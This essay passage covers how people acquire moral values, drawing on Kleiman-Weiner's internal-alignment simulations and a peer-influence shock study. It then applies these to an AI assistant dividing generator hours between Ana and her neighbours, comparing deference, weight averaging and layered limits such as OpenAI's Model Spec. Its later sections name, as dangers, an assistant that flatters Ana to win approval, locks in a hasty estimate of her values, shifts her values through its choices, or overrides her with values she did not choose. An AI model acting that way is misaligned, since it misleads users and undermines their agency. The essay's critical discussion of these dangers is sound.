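Averaging can only blend values that somebody already holds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add a second process, internal alignment, in which a learner adjusts her principles to match her feelings about particular people. She tries to make this as large as possible:

U = −Σᵢ [αᵢ − Σₚ wₚfₚ(i)]²

As before, αᵢ includes any personal attachment to person i, while the sum inside the brackets is how much she should value that person by her principles alone.

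Suppose Ben puts a weight of 0.4 on his in-group and 0.1 on all people, so he values members of his group at 0.5 and outsiders at 0.1. He knows ten outsiders and falls in love with one, which raises her value to him from 0.1 to 1.1. His principles assign the same value to all ten, so no weights can match his feelings exactly. The best match is a weight of 0.2 on all people and 0.3 on the in-group. With these weights, Ben still values members of his group at 0.5, but he values the other nine outsiders at 0.2, twice as much as before.

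Oddly, the formula always adds the attachment to whatever the principles imply, so the gap never closes. If Ben repeats the adjustment with the same attachment, his weight on all people rises to 0.3, and after four rounds he no longer favours his in-group at all. A real person's feelings might well stop changing the weights long before that.

The principle that changes depends on who the new friend is. In the simulations, learners from a narrow-minded society shifted weight from kin towards the in-group when they became attached to one of its members. An attachment to a cooperative outsider shifted them towards indirect reciprocity. When the outsider was also outside the cooperative circle, only valuing all people could explain the attachment, so learners gave that principle more weight. Hatred narrowed the values of learners who had started out impartial.

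People can also remove such a conflict in other ways. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a homophobic father who finds out that his child is gay. He may come to care less about the boundary between the groups, redraw it so that only his child counts as an insider, or love the child less. Their simulations include only the first response.

### From one generation to the next

To see how these processes change a society, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated generations of learners. Each generation inferred the previous one's values, set its own, and then served as the example for the next. An exemplar who influenced 75% of a narrow-minded society moved its average values further than one who influenced 25%. In both cases the values shifted immediately and then stayed at the new level. They kept changing only when the exemplar's influence outlasted the exemplar, as it might through stories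 about a saint.

New attachments could change a society's norm without an exemplar. When people formed them at random, about half were with outsiders. If 5% of people formed a new attachment in each generation, values hardly moved. At 15% the society became impartial after many generations, and at 25% it took only three. But people mostly become attached to those they meet, who in this society were mostly from their own group. When attachments formed that way, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake narrow ones, even at the 25% rate. When the researchers switched off internal alignment, attachments caused little or no change, whatever the rate.

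Simulated societies that started out impartial stayed that way even when most new attachments were within the group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect". It occurs because a principle of valuing everyone already covers one's friends. However, these simulations included only positive attachments. Their results for individuals show that hatred narrows values, so a society in which people also made enemies could become less impartial. The simulations show what would happen if people changed in these two ways, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

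### What fifty predictions do to the observer

*How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* (Yu, Siegel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learning a stranger's values changes one's own. The 68 participants first made 48 choices in the shock task, trading money for themselves against shocks for a person in the next room, and knew that one of these choices would count for real. They then predicted 50 such choices by a peer, with feedback after each, and finally repeated their own 48 choices. Half had a kind peer, who would give up as much as $4 to spare the other person one shock. The other half had a harsh peer, who would give up no more than 25 cents.

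By the last ten trials, participants predicted the peer's choices with 87% accuracy, compared with 78% in an online version with hypothetical shocks. The researchers simulated the peers and made them almost perfectly consistent, so their preferences were easier to learn than most real people's.

The participants' own values moved partway towards the peer's. The kind peer had a harm aversion (the weight κ from the earlier shock studies) of 0.8, and the harsh peer had one of 0.2.

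| Peer | Participants' κ before | After | Share of the distance to the peer | Change in the money they wanted per shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.44 | 0.52 | 22% | +38% |
| Harsh | 0.50 | 0.41 | 30% | −31% |

In a drift-diffusion model of participants' choices, the other person's pain had a larger effect on the drift after the kind peer, and money had a larger effect after the harsh peer. Participants could also have been imitating the peer, by leaning towards one kind of option before they had looked at the amounts. They did lean towards the harmful option after the harsh peer, but their lean towards the helpful option after the kind peer was not statistically significant. A model in which only the lean changed fitted worse than one in which only the weights on pain and money changed, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

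The study left out ten people whose initial values were more extreme than their peer's. This exclusion could have created part of the effect, because some of them would have scored as extreme by chance and moved back on the second round, away from the peer. But Yu and colleagues got the same result when they applied identical cut-offs to both groups.

These results only partly fit external alignment, in which people move towards those they value. Participants liked the kind peer better and thought that peer more moral, yet they moved about as far towards the harsh one. With 34 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The weights in the drift also changed more in participants who were similar to their peer from the start. Under the averaging formula, people should move further towards a less similar peer, unless they also value that peer less.

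Participants weren't very good at noticing the harsh peer's influence. Among those who had watched the kind peer, people who reported a bigger change in their choices had come to give more weight to pain. For those who had watched the harsh peer, the reported change was unrelated to how much more weight they gave to money. The session took about two hours, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted.

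### Why an assistant shouldn't simply copy Ana

An AI agent can estimate Ana's weights accurately without those weights affecting its own aims. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest going further and building machines that acquire values as the children in their simulations do, partly from the people they interact with.

An agent that copied Ana's weights literally would put 0.40 on itself, because that is the weight she puts on herself. Her weight on kin would have no effect, because the agent has no relatives. When Mia copies her mother's weights, she favours her own family, which will one day include people Ana has never met. An assistant acting for Ana needs to apply her weights from Ana's position, which it can do without holding them itself. It still needs some aim of its own, such as helping Ana, and some limit on what it will do for her.

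Suppose a storm cuts off the power to Ana's building. A generator has enough fuel for 20 hours and can supply one flat at a time. Ana is in charge of the schedule and leaves it to her assistant, which must divide the hours between her and four neighbours she has never met. Their only connection to her is that they belong to the same in-group. By the weights given earlier, a unit of welfare counts 0.40 if it goes to Ana and 0.09 if it goes to any one of the neighbours.

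Assume that an extra hour is worth less to people who already have many, in inverse proportion to the number they have. The split that Ana's weights favour is then proportional to the weights, and her share is

0.40 / (0.40 + 4 × 0.09) = 53%

She gets 10.5 hours and each neighbour gets 2.4. An equal split would give everyone 4.

### Should it do what she would do?

The case for deferring to Ana starts with respect for her judgment. She may know things the assistant doesn't, for example that she has insulin in the fridge, and she has to answer to her neighbours afterwards. An assistant that overrode her would be imposing somebody else's values, presumably its developer's. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting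 its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

That argument is strong when the consequences fall on Ana. It is much weaker for the generator, because the neighbours lose what she gains and never agreed to be governed by her values. It also fails if everyone relies on it. If all five had weights like Ana's, and each had an assistant that claimed the share those weights favoured, the assistants would claim about 53 hours when only 20 are available. Something other than the users' own values has to settle the conflict.

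Flattery is a separate danger. An assistant that aims for Ana's approval has a reason to tell her that 10.5 hours is perfectly fair. It may also describe her as more generous than she is and treat her agreement as evidence that the description is accurate, though the film study suggested that such agreement is a poor check.

Deference can also lead an assistant to keep acting on a hasty answer. People often answer difficult dilemmas differently on different days. Suppose the assistant based its estimate on something Ana said in the middle of the storm, and on a calmer day she would value a neighbour's welfare at 0.20 instead of 0.09, which would make her share 6.7 hours. If the assistant keeps applying the first estimate without asking, she has no occasion to revise it, and the assistant gets no evidence against it. Gârbacea lists this kind of value lock-in among the dangers of personalised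 AI, along with filter bubbles and psychological manipulation.

The peer-influence study suggests that if Ana watches her assistant make choices on her behalf, her values may drift towards its estimate of them, so a wrong estimate would slowly come to look right. Nobody in that study watched an AI system, so this is only a possibility, but an agent that checks its estimates against Ana's later choices should allow for this drift.

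### Letting everyone vote

An early proposal for self-driving cars combined many people's moral preferences so that no one person's decided the outcome. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu and colleagues used data from 1.3 million Moral Machine users. They fitted a set of weights to each person's answers and averaged the weights into a single model. The car would choose the option that this model scored highest, to approximate what the users would decide if they could vote on each dilemma as it arose.

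For the generator, this would mean averaging the weights of all five residents, each from their own position. If they all have weights like Ana's, each person's welfare counts equally and everyone gets 4 hours. None of the five would have chosen that split on their own, but it is easier to defend to all of them than giving 10.5 hours to whoever runs the schedule.

Averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. If nine people slightly prefer passengers, each with a weight of −0.2 on pedestrians, and a tenth has a weight of 3, the average is 0.12 in favour of pedestrians. The overall scale of someone's weights partly reflects how consistently they answer, so the tenth person may have outweighed the other nine just by answering more consistently.

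People in a minority can also lose every time. Gârbacea points out that if 60% of users want direct answers, a chatbot trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to averaged scores, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but it illustrates that any way of combining preferences involves a value judgment. A vote also seems out of place when a choice affects only Ana. Her neighbours have no obvious claim to a say in how bluntly her assistant talks to her.

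### Personalisation within limits

Another approach is for the agent to follow each user's values, but only within limits that the user can't change. Kirk and colleagues proposed a three-level version for language models in 2023. Governments set limits for everybody, the organisation that provides the model adds its own, and users adapt the model to themselves within both.

Gârbacea also favours limits that apply to everyone, and argues that personalisation within them helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for the style of an explanation, since Ana can have short answers and Carla long ones. But it isn't true of the generator, because every extra hour for Ana leaves an hour less for somebody else. Limits that only rule out dangerous behaviour would still allow her 10.5 hours. They would also need a rule about sharing, such as a minimum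 of 3 hours for every flat.

| How the assistant decides | Ana | Each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights alone | 10.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Ana's weights, with a minimum of 3 hours each | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Average of all five residents' weights | 4 hours | 4 hours |

The minimum protects the neighbours from the worst effects of Ana's priorities and still leaves her some say. But somebody has to choose the number, and a minimum of 4 hours would leave no room for her values. The residents could vote on the minimum, which would combine the two approaches.

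### OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that a model's instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and OpenAI explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

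The structure resembles Kirk and colleagues' levels. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. Some boundaries are absolute. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, bar everyone from using the models to facilitate critical and high severity harms such as acts of violence. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes for AI that more people can "help shape", but it writes the Spec itself and doesn't put it to a vote of the kind Noothigattu and colleagues proposed.

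The new version addresses hasty answers. A model should consider how a user might respond to better information or more time to think, and may raise this with the user. OpenAI's example is an angry email that someone might regret sending. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Newsroom America describes a new section on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that models shouldn't overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request. So Ana's assistant could use its 53% estimate to draft a schedule, but it should show her the draft rather than treat the estimate as her consent.

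Her neighbours get less definite protection. The value of care covers the circumstances of people affected by a model's actions, and harm minimization covers foreseeable consequences. Both give the assistant reason to point out that each neighbour would have only 2.4 hours. But neither sets a number at which it should refuse if Ana insists, and her request is far from crossing any red line. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers and so teaching little about difficult cases, such as this one. Users can also now override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, though Mowshowitz notes that this may change little in practice.

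The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Spec is mostly a set of rules for action, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the emphasis on character in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The new version drops a section that told models to love humanity, which Mowshowitz regrets. An assistant that itself cared about the neighbours might argue for them even when no rule required it to. But it would also be acting on values that Ana didn't choose, and she would have to trust whoever trained it to have chosen them well.
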